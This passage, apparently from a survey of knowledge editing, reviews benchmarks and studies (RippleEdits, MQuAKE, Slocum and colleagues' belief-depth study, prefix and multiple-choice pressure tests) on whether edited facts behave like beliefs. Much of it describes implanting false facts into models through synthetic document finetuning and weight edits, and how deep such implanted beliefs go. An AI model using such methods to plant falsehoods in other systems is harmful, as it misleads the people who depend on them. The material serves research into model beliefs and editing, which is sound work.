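An editor now raises $A$ to 0.95, and the rule gives

$$P'(B) = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

An editor that leaves $B$ at 0.304 makes the model's probabilities incoherent. A gambler who used them to price bets would accept a combination of bets that loses 37.6 cents for every one-dollar bet on $B$, whichever claims are true.

Changing the conditional probabilities instead could avoid the incoherence, but with $A$ at 0.95 and $B$ at 0.304, $P'(B|A)$ would have to lie between about 0.27 and 0.32. Studying architecture would then no longer make a career in it likely, and an edit about one man's education gives no grounds for that change.

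Jeffrey's rule takes $q$ as given, whether or not the change to $A$ was warranted. A model that moved $B$ to exactly 0.68 would be coherent, but its belief about the man's education would have no more support than before. An edit's spread to related facts is therefore evidence that it has produced something that works like a belief, but not that the belief has any grounds.

Applying the rule to a real model also requires deciding which number counts as $P$. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to a sentence that ends "I am 80% sure of it". An edit might change only one of these. Full coherence would also take a great deal of memory and computation. Thirty yes-or-no claims have more than a billion combinations of truth values, and Harman objected to conditionalization because nobody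 could store prior probabilities for so many. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that models that act in the world should not use all their computation to make their beliefs coherent.

### Edited models compared with an exact Bayesian

For ordinary facts, nobody knows the right values of $P(B|A)$, so Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate them. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used ten relations in five pairs, so that one property made another more likely. For example, place of education affected occupation, and place of birth affected citizenship. From these they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 facts. They deliberately added noise, so that at least six of the ten plain sentences about each fact gave the correct object but the rest could give others. The corpus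 also included sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences that called a claim true or false.

They then trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this corpus from scratch, until it had memorised more than 90 percent of the facts. Alongside it they fitted a Bayesian model that learns by counting. It begins with a count of one for every possible object and adds one each time a sentence names that object. For example, if there were four possible universities, and eight sentences placed Arthur Green at Harvard and two at Yale, the probability of Harvard would be $(1+8)/(4+10)$, or about 0.64. For a dependent property it takes a weighted average:

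$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

The subject $s$ is Arthur Green, $r_u$ is the relation "educated at" with possible objects $o_u$, and $r_d$ is "occupation" with possible objects $o_d$. The formula has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, with many possible universities in place of $A$ and not $A$.

The Bayesian model treats an edit request as a new observation, with just enough weight to give the requested object a probability of at least 0.95. In the example with four universities, moving Arthur Green to Yale would take a weight of 206, equivalent to 206 more sentences placing him there. The benchmark thus measures whether the language model responds to the edit as it should respond to evidence that strong. However, the language model received only a finetuning update to its feed-forward matrices, using rank-one LoRA for 40 steps, which Hase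 and colleagues describe as extremely similar to ROME.

They ran 5,000 test cases. The most telling were those in which the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question about the same subject:

| Question | Agreement with the Bayesian answer, before and after the edit | Average error in probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% → 100% | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |
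| Same relation, different subject | 91% → 90% | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Different relation, different subject | 98% → 98% | 0.34 → 0.34 |

The edit worked on its own prompt and had almost no harmful effect on the model's answers about other subjects, so it would have scored well on efficacy and on most tests of specificity. But the model did not update the facts that depended on the edited one. In one case, Hase and colleagues changed the university attended by a writer, Grace Stone Coates. In their artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. It also failed to accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true", although it gave the new university a high probability when completing the plain sentence.

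That last failure is weak evidence because the model assigned inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences even before any edit, and it seems never to have learned what the logical words mean. Across all requests, the average gap between the probability of a fact and the probability of its being called true was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the model is small and lacks basic logical abilities, and that a larger one might do better. They also tested only one editing method. The 1 percent result is harder to explain by a general lack of ability, since the same model answered 97 percent of the dependent questions correctly before the edits. It had learned people's occupations, but editing a person's education did not change the occupation it gave for them.

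### What an edit request leaves undetermined

The artificial world had a correct answer for every dependent fact because its designers had decided what depended on what. Hase and colleagues argue that in the real world, an edit request usually doesn't determine what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the request gives no reason to prefer one of these. Simple negations have the same problem, since an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

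The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing whichever of these possibilities is most similar to the actual world. His method gives plausible results in some cases, but in others nobody can tell which possibility is closer. It helps least with the drastic edits that would test an editing method hardest. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

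The right response to new evidence also depends on what the model already believes. Two people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so an odd answer after an edit might come from a faulty revision or from a sensible revision of unusual beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers. Even when these beliefs are known, the strength of a connection between facts can be hard to estimate. For example, experts may disagree about how likely a new vertebrate species is to be venomous, and averaging their estimates can produce a number that none of them would accept.

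An edit request also usually lacks a source. A model should treat "The Space Needle is in London" differently depending on whether it came from an official announcement or from a stranger trying to mislead the model. Editing benchmarks seldom specify which case applies, even though developers want models to accept developers' corrections and resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users.

A universe context settles some of these questions in advance, but it can't list every consequence of the inserted fact. Researchers who score an edited model on related facts must therefore decide which changes count as correct. They can either build a world whose dependencies they control or test only consequences that are hard to dispute.

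## Consistency tests: whether related answers change with the edit

In a consistency test, the tester edits a model, works out which other answers depend on the edit, and checks whether those answers change while the rest stay the same. The same reasoning applies to people's beliefs. Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris would also expect it to be in France and a long flight from Portland. If they still gave directions to it from downtown Seattle, we would doubt that they really believed it.

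The hard part of a consistency test is deciding which answers should change after an edit. Hase and colleagues solved this by using an artificial world in which they controlled how facts depended on one another. The first benchmarks for ordinary models instead used consequences that few people would dispute, such as the fact that children of the same mother are siblings.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit implies its "ripple effects". Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts within two steps of the edited one in Wikidata. In one item, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and six kinds of question follow:

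- Logical generalization: being siblings works in both directions, so Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
- Composition through the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Composition through another subject: Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of that label's founder should now include Carminowe.
- Aliasing: the change should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
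- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The benchmark contains 2,000 facts that Wikidata had recently added, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones, with an average of about 19 to 27 questions per edit, depending on the group. Cohen and colleagues used it to test ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn an ordinary finetuning update into a more targeted one. They counted only edits that worked on the prompt used to make them, and only questions whose relevant facts the model knew before the edit, so a failed edit or missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer.

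| Kind of question (GPT-2 XL, average accuracy in percent) | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition through the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition through another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Averaged over all six kinds of question, these methods scored between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of edits. Aliasing questions raised the averages, since accuracy on them never fell below 86.8 percent, but they nearly restate the original question. Edits to popular subjects did worse on logical generalization. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

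The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that the edit is precise. The model answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, and none of the answers should have changed. After a ROME edit, it got about six in ten wrong. CounterFact's specificity score misses these errors because it is based on questions about other subjects, such as neighbouring landmarks, rather than other properties of the edited subject. The pattern is consistent with how ROME works, since its key represents only the subject and the new value appears whatever the question about that subject is.

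Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers from each of several edited models by type. After edits with ROME, LLaMA (7 billion weights) gave the old answer in only 20.5 percent of these failures. In 45 percent it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5 percent it named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. The edits therefore often affected related answers too, but made them wrong instead of consistent with the edit.

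For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the edit in the prompt, in sentences that began "Imagine that". This method scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. On GPT-3, whose weights were not public, its average score ranged from 77.7 to 90.3 percent across the three sets of edits.

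### Multi-hop questions

A second benchmark from the same year tests composition over longer distances. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, started from chains of two to four facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next:

$$(s_1, r_1, o_1),\ (s_2, r_2, o_2),\ \dots,\ (s_n, r_n, o_n), \qquad o_i = s_{i+1}$$

A multi-hop question names only the first subject in a chain of facts, and its answer is the last object. One example is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar, so the original answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. Two facts are then edited so that WALL-E's creator is James Watt and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the answer should change to Beijing.

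Zhong and colleagues built 9,218 such items, keeping only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall one by one, and tested on a subset of 3,000. They had ChatGPT write three wordings of each question and counted an item as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly. They also tried prompting the model to reason step by step.

| GPT-J | Recalls the edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Multi-hop question | Multi-hop, step by step |
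|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every link for 91.3 percent of the items but correctly answered only 7 percent of the multi-hop questions, down from 40.5 percent before editing. This drop somewhat overstates the damage from editing, because GPT-J could have learned some of the original answers directly from its training text, without combining facts, whereas no text places the employer of WALL-E's creator in Beijing. The unedited model's score is still a useful baseline for edited models. Even with learned facts, GPT-J missed about 60 percent of the combined answers when it could recall every link, so a few wrong answers don't show that an inserted fact is unlike a learned one.

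ROME's low scores may be partly due to how it works. The edit about the University of Glasgow takes effect when the model processes that name, which the question never mentions. A model that reasons step by step may write the name and so trigger the edit, which would explain why ROME's score rose to 19.9 percent with a step-by-step prompt. The missing name can't fully explain the low scores, because even with that prompt the score was only half that of the unedited model.

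The results were no better with real changes in the world. Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and built 1,868 more items from facts that had changed, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. One question was who is married to the British prime minister. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled all of the new facts but correctly answered 0.3 percent of the multi-hop questions, or 11.3 percent when it reasoned step by step. MEND did better on these items, with 38.2 percent correct step by step, compared with 46.8 percent for the unedited model on the original questions.

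As an alternative, Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which stores the edits in a searchable list outside the model. The model breaks a question into simpler ones and drafts an answer to each. A search finds the edit closest to each simpler question, and the model checks whether that edit contradicts its draft. When the list held the edits for one item, GPT-J answered 38.9 percent of the counterfactual questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 52.1 percent. When it held the edits for all 3,000 items, those scores fell to 14.2 and 30.9 percent. GPT-J scored 5.4 percent when MEMIT wrote the same number of edits into its weights.

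Both benchmarks appeared before AlphaEdit, whose null-space projection protects old facts but doesn't make dependent facts change. In their October 2025 study, Slocum and colleagues chose AlphaEdit as a state-of-the-art mechanistic method, and it did poorly there too.

### The design of the belief-depth study

The questions in RippleEdits and MQuAKE have exact answers, which makes them easy to mark but limits them to names and places. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use an inserted fact in practical work and in informal, everyday reasoning. They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they compared the unedited model with three versions that received the fact through a system prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document finetuning. They tried several variations of each method and kept the best of each.

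The 24 facts fall into four plausibility classes: events after the knowledge cutoff, false events from before it, subtle falsehoods and egregious falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues assigned the classes by rule of thumb, so they also looked for a more objective measure of plausibility. The unedited model's ratings of each false fact, from 1 to 10, only weakly predicted how well finetuning would work. The probability it gave to the false answer in a two-option question was a better predictor, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their measures. Finetuning thus works better on falsehoods to which the model already gives a fairly high probability, even if its ratings don't reflect this.

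Three tests measure what the study calls generality. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, they work as follows:

- Downstream tasks give the model a job in which the fact matters. It might have to write code for a smart oven or make a web page with a sample recipe, and the question is whether 450 turns up in the result.
- Causal implications are questions about a direct consequence of the fact that never mention the fact itself. One asks about temperature-related safety rules in the kitchens of commercial bakeries.
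- Fermi estimates are rough calculations built up from assumptions. The model might estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, and so on how hot they run.

The score is the share of answers that fit the false fact better than the true one. Unlike a multi-hop question, a Fermi question has no single right answer that the tester could deduce from the edit. The test only measures whether the false fact affects the reasoning.

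### Results by method and plausibility class

AlphaEdit failed on all three tests, while prompting and synthetic document finetuning both did well. On downstream tasks, models edited in either of these two ways used the false fact at high rates in every class except the egregious falsehoods, and the effect extended to causal questions and Fermi estimates. It sometimes extended to distantly related questions too. For instance, a model finetuned on a false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

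The high scores for events after the knowledge cutoff mean less than the others, because the unedited model also scored high on them. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events never happened. A model with no information about the period would rate those versions as more likely even without editing. The results for false events from before the cutoff and for subtle falsehoods are more informative, because the inserted fact had to displace something the model had learned.

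Success with finetuning is more surprising than success with prompting, because a prompted model has the claim in its context while it works. Finetuning used only documents written like web pages, articles and textbooks, and the model then had to use their content in tasks with tools and detailed requirements. Slocum and colleagues also found that models trained only on English documents gave the false answer as often when direct questions about the facts were translated into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as they did in English.

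The variety of the documents may explain why finetuning on them spreads a fact so much further than AlphaEdit does. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them, with only paraphrases of the universe context at the low end. Models trained on paraphrases repeated the false fact in answer to direct questions about as readily as the others, but more variety greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. A model trained on a repair manual and a safety notice that mention 450-degree ovens, as well as a recipe, has been trained to predict text about the consequences of the false fact. A good score may therefore come partly from consequences that the documents spelled out, and only partly from any that the model inferred.

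Breaking each story into single statements put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage in this comparison. One inserted story, about a Kansas vote on abortion rights, included the result for a constitutional amendment. If the edit contains only "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", nothing connects it with the rest of the story. If it adds the state, year and topic, the activation that AlphaEdit uses as the key also contains information about those words, and the edit attaches to them as well as to the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried writing many more versions of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve the results. Their result shows that mechanistic editing is a poor way to insert a complicated story. For simple facts, RippleEdits and MQuAKE are still the stronger evidence against it, because their format suits the method and edited models still answer related questions incorrectly.

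### What the answers look like

Slocum and colleagues published sample answers for another of their false facts, "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring". According to its universe context, a Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously set their prices at levels related to the Fibonacci sequence, and a hedge fund that used the discovery improved its predictions by 23 percent.

For the test of causal implications, they asked each model whether a master's programme in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience or concentrate on quantitative methods. The finetuned model recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing Marconi's research and the hedge fund. The prompted model gave the same recommendation and evidence in almost the same words. The model edited with AlphaEdit listed arguments for both options and proposed a compromise, without mentioning Fibonacci.

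The Fermi estimates are harder to interpret. The question was how much tuition graduate programmes combining behavioural psychology with quantitative finance bring in each year in the northeastern United States. The finetuned model cited the false Fibonacci research as a cause of growing demand and estimated about 66 million dollars, including 12.7 million from research partnerships, which weren't part of the question. The prompted model also cited the research but estimated 23 million, almost the same as the 23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't cite it. This shows that an answer can mention a fact without the fact making much difference to the conclusion. However, these are single examples, and estimates of this kind vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

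Some of the questions also contain hints. In the downstream task for this fact, the model has to improve a trading algorithm, and the instructions include half of the false claim, that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. A model could pick up the connection from the instructions, so the task is less indirect than described.

### How the scoring affects the result

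Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the fact. Slocum and colleagues left out the answers it couldn't classify. This is reasonable, since much of what a model writes about bakery safety is compatible with either temperature, but it means the score doesn't measure how often the fact came up. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 don't bear on oven temperature, 36 fit the false 450 degrees and 4 fit the true 350. Its score is 90 percent, although the false fact affected only about a third of its answers.

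Leaving out unusable answers can also distort comparisons, because models differ in how often they give usable ones. In a separate test with direct questions about events after the cutoff, the unedited model declined to answer half the time, and the finetuned model 20 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues scored that test using only the answers the models gave.

Finetuning also complicates these tests by making the inserted topic more prominent in whatever the model writes. One inserted fact concerned strong trial results and unanimous approval for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A finetuned model brought up Relyvrio as an example when asked how American regulators usually evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and mentioned it again when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The fixed tag and the ordinary web pages in the training data reduced this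 tendency, but the final models still mentioned the inserted topic somewhat more often than the unedited model did. A model with this tendency will score well on a test that counts signs of the fact in loosely related answers. Adding questions on which the fact should make no difference would help to separate the tendency from real inference.

### Downstream and negated beliefs in Llama 3

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an independent study published on an online forum, included questions of that kind. It finetuned two smaller models, Llama 3 with 8 billion and with 3 billion weights, on synthetic documents for three egregious falsehoods: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the claim that the results of calculations depend on where on Earth someone does them.

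For each falsehood, the study used 20 "downstream" statements, which the falsehood makes more likely without proving them. For the dwarf planet, one is that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The study also used the negations of those statements, which should become less likely, and 20 unrelated controls, such as a claim that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. It measured the model's degree of belief in each statement with a probe, a simple classifier that converts the model's activations into a probability that the statement is true. The figures therefore describe the probe's output, not the answers the model would give.

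| Falsehood and model | Target: before, change | Downstream: before, change | Negated: before, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking, 3B | 0.27, +0.53 | 0.48, +0.27 | 0.40, −0.06 |
| Cake baking, 8B | 0.09, +0.38 | 0.47, −0.02 | 0.40, −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94, +0.05 | 0.82, +0.05 | 0.38, 0 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85, +0.09 | 0.68, −0.06 | 0.29, −0.03 |
| Variable mathematics, 3B | 0.68, +0.21 | 0.64, +0.10 | 0.59, −0.22 |
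| Variable mathematics, 8B | 0.40, +0.54 | 0.44, +0.16 | 0.54, −0.26 |

The target statement became more likely in all six cases. In the smaller model, the downstream statements also became more likely each time. In the larger model, they clearly did so only for the claim about mathematics. With the cake instructions, the larger model's target rose by 0.38 while the downstream statements hardly changed, which looks like the isolated change that RippleEdits and MQuAKE were designed to detect.

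The dwarf planet results, however, provide almost no evidence, because both models already gave the discovery a high probability before training. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of a dependent claim can't change more than the probability of the claim it depends on. In the larger model, the probability of the downstream statements could therefore have risen by at most 0.09, which is too little to measure reliably with 20 statements.

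The control statements also weaken the result for the smaller model, because their probabilities changed too, although they were unrelated to the falsehoods. Some of the apparent spread could therefore be a general disturbance. In the larger model, the control probabilities were much more stable. The probabilities were also incoherent before training. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but for the dwarf planet, the smaller model's averages added up to 1.20.

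The study also checked 40 plain statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. Before finetuning, the larger model assigned an average probability of 0.90 to the true statements and 0.02 to the false ones, a gap of 0.88. Training on the falsehoods reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogues about booking flights left it unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Training on falsehoods may therefore make a model worse at separating true statements from false ones in general, but so can training on a different subject. The probabilities of downstream statements tended to rise if they began very low, and those of negations tended to fall if they began high. A general drift towards the middle would produce much the same pattern, although the controls showed no such trend.

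These models are far smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues used, and they learned only egregious falsehoods, the hardest class to insert, so the mixed results are compatible with Llama 3.3 70B's good scores on more plausible facts. But the mixed results cast doubt on whether finetuning on documents always changes related beliefs, even when it changes the target belief a great deal.

### Using a fact without holding it

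Several of the methods that did best on these tests leave the model's weights unchanged. On RippleEdits, the best results came from telling the model to imagine that the fact was true. MeLLo, which keeps its facts in a list outside the model, did better than the weight editors on MQuAKE. In the belief-depth study, a system prompt was enough to make the model write code and calculate budgets as if the false fact were true.

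This is the expected result if a consistency test measures how well a model can reason from a premise. A novelist who sets a story in a world with inverse-cube gravity has to work out what happens to the orbits, and a careful one might do this better than someone who believes in inverse-cube gravity but has never thought about orbits. Imagining a premise and believing it require the same inferences, but they lead to different answers when someone asks whether the premise is true. When Slocum and colleagues asked their models this, the prompted ones often went back to the true answer.

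## Pressure tests: whether the inserted fact survives challenge

A pressure test checks whether a model that gives the inserted fact when asked keeps giving it when challenged. The tester might mention the old answer, offer it as an alternative, argue for it or tell the model to think for longer. If an edit has only made the inserted answer, "Paris", the likely next word after a certain kind of prompt, the model may return to the original answer, "Seattle", when anything else in its input favours it.

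Models sometimes drop learned facts under pressure too. Dropping an inserted fact therefore shows that it is weaker than a learned one only if the model would have kept a learned fact in the same test, and not every study makes that comparison.

### Prefixes that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used a mild form of pressure: they put some text about the old answer in front of the prompt. In their main example, an edit changes the completion of "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model gives the new answer to that prompt, but if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, it goes back to Joe Biden. They call an edit superficial when

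$$f'(x) = o^{*} \quad \text{but} \quad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

Here $f'$ is the edited model, $x$ is a prompt about the edited fact, $o$ is the old answer and $o^{*}$ is the new one. The expression $a \oplus x$ means $x$ with the prefix $a$ in front.

The three prefixes were a summary of the old answer from Wikipedia (at most three sentences), the old answer repeated several times, and a yes-or-no question like the one about Joe Biden. Only the Wikipedia summary contains any claims, and a summary about Seattle may not mention the Space Needle. For facts from CounterFact, the table gives the share of test cases in which Llama 3 (8B, Instruct) went back to the old answer.

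| Method | Efficacy (Wikipedia cases) | Reverts after Wikipedia summary | Reverts after repetition | Reverts after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100 | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| ROME | 100 | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

AlphaEdit has perfect efficacy on the Wikipedia cases but still reverts in almost three quarters of them. These rates don't measure how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected cases where edits had failed. They started with facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited each one with ROME, and kept only those for which a prefix made the edited model give the old answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the remaining cases, which gave 1,011 from CounterFact. They don't report how many edits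 they discarded.

Suppose a Wikipedia summary brings back the old answer for only 10 of every 100 edits made with the screening methods. The test set would contain just those 10, and AlphaEdit's 72.5 percent failure rate would mean about 7 failures among the original 100 edits. The true figure would be higher if AlphaEdit also failed on some of the 90 discarded edits, on which nobody tested it.

The screening also affects the comparison between methods, since it favours cases where ROME, MEMIT or MEND fail. AlphaEdit wasn't used in the screening and still reverted more often than those three after the Wikipedia summary and after repetition, so the selection can't explain its worse results. But the rates vary between models and datasets. On zsRE cases, AlphaEdit reverted after the Wikipedia summary 27 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model.

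The study doesn't run the same test on facts the model learned in training. A researcher could do so by putting a summary about Paris before the Space Needle prompt and counting how often an unedited model switches from Seattle to Paris. Repeating a city's name several times probably makes any model more likely to produce it, so some of the reversions may come from a general tendency to reuse words from the input.

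### Attention heads that carry the old answer

Xie and colleagues studied how the prefixes work by running models edited with ROME and MEMIT on the same prompt with and without a prefix. They copied single hidden states from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying an early-layer state at the subject's last token, where these methods make their edits, lowered the probability of the new answer. Copying a late-layer state at the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the next word, made the old answer more probable than the new one.

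The "logit lens" converts an intermediate vector into token probabilities as if it were the network's final output. Applied to the early layers, it showed that with the prefix, the new answer was weaker at the subject's last token in roughly layers 5 to 15 but still ranked above the old one. The prefix therefore weakens the edit at that position without restoring the old fact. This may be because ROME computes its key from short openings, so a much longer prefix could produce a key that the edit responds to less.

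The old answer enters later, through attention. An attention module has several heads, each of which reads separately from earlier tokens. In the late layers, certain heads added vectors that decoded to the old answer under the logit lens. When Xie and colleagues set the output of these heads to zero in Llama 3 edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. The heads contribute to the reversion, but the old answer remained more probable than the new one without them.

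They also broke down each head's output matrix into separate directions by singular value decomposition:

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$$

The head's output $z$ is a weighted sum of fixed directions $u_i$, with weights $\lambda_i$ that depend on the input. In one head of layer 27, Xie and colleagues took the 5 percent of directions that contributed most to the old answer. When they decoded these directions together, the old answer was among the top five tokens in 64 percent of cases, and the new answer in under 5 percent. Removing the most important tenth of the directions lowered the probability of the old answer from 61.4 to 48.6 percent.

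Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. That would fit how the edits work, since ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward matrices, not attention weights. But the prefixes contain the old answer, and an attention head can copy a name from earlier in the text without storing any fact about it. The directions in a head's matrix limit what the head can write, but the input determines which of those directions it uses, so the measurements are compatible with both recall and copying.

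Another experiment gives some support to the idea that the model recalls the original answer. Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to stop answering questions about certain subjects, then searched for strings of tokens that made it answer again. These strings needn't contain the answer. Late attention heads again added the supposedly forgotten answer, and removing the most important tenth of their directions cut its probability from 54 to 29 percent. However, this model had learned to refuse rather than to give a new answer, and the experiment covers only 50 questions.

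### Surface compliance and the multiple-choice test

A tester can also make the model choose between the old answer and the new one, instead of slipping the old one in beforehand. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts from zsRE into Llama 3 (8B, Instruct). In one case, the unedited model answers that "Aubert" discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit supplies the correct name, John Russell Hind. The edited model then gets the same question with both names as options, and one version of the test also offers "I am uncertain / not sure".

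Gu and colleagues compared the choices with three standard ways to score edits. The most lenient is exact match with "teacher forcing". The scorer gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer and checks whether it predicts the next one, so a model that would have started with the wrong name can still get credit for the rest of the right one. Exact match without teacher forcing requires the model to write the whole answer on its own, and the third method uses another language model to judge the answer. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit, which treats editing as a reinforcement learning problem, and UltraEdit, which requires no training of its own.

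| Editor | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, unaided | Language model as judge | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

Gu and colleagues call it "surface compliance" when an edited model writes the new answer unaided but doesn't pick it from the options. This seems to be common with RLEdit, which made the model write the new answer 72.5 percent of the time but choose it only 41.9 percent of the time. After RLEdit, the new answer's log-probability in open completion was on average 8.17 higher than the old answer's. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable.

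The problem is much less apparent in AlphaEdit's overall rates. Its score drops by about 17 points from teacher forcing to multiple choice, but it drops just as much from teacher forcing to unaided writing. AlphaEdit also steadily worsened the model's performance on general benchmarks as the number of edits grew.

The evidence against RLEdit and UltraEdit isn't entirely consistent. Gu and colleagues write that these editors made the model choose the new answer less often than before editing, but the rates in their table are slightly higher than the unedited model's. The discrepancy may depend on whether the model could choose "uncertain", which they don't specify for these rates.

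### Whether multiple choice measures belief

People usually find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it. Someone who writes that Hind discovered the asteroid but chooses Aubert when offered both names seems to have memorised a response without forming an opinion about who discovered it. A multiple-choice question also puts the old and new answers in direct competition, which an open question doesn't do.

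Still, the test differs from an open question in ways that have little to do with belief. The edit trained the model to write "John Russell Hind" after the question, but the test requires the letter B. The test also shows the old answer, and the prefix experiments suggest that this alone can make a model more likely to return to it.

The results depend heavily on format even without an edit. Gu and colleagues tested the unedited model with three wordings and both orders of the options. It picked the eventual edit target about 40 percent of the time with two options and about 50 percent when the researchers added "uncertain", although an extra option should, if anything, take choices away from the others. In the main comparison, the unedited model picked the target 33.7 percent of the time. AlphaEdit raised that rate by 46 points, but RLEdit raised it by only 8, less than the effect of changing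 the format. The test can therefore detect a large change in what the model accepts, but it is too unstable to settle much about RLEdit or UltraEdit.

Multiple choice is best treated as another format in which a model's belief should be evident. Inserted facts can pass this test. Slocum and colleagues got similar results from open and two-option questions for facts inserted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

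### Passages for and against the edit

Gu and colleagues also gave the model short passages, about 60 words each, before it chose an answer. Some supported the old answer, and the unedited model had generated these from memory. Others supported the new answer, and others discussed an unrelated subject. The rest supported a third answer that wasn't among the options, such as the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding for the asteroid. The table shows the percentage of times the model chose the new answer.

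| Editor | No passage | For the old answer | For the new answer | For a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

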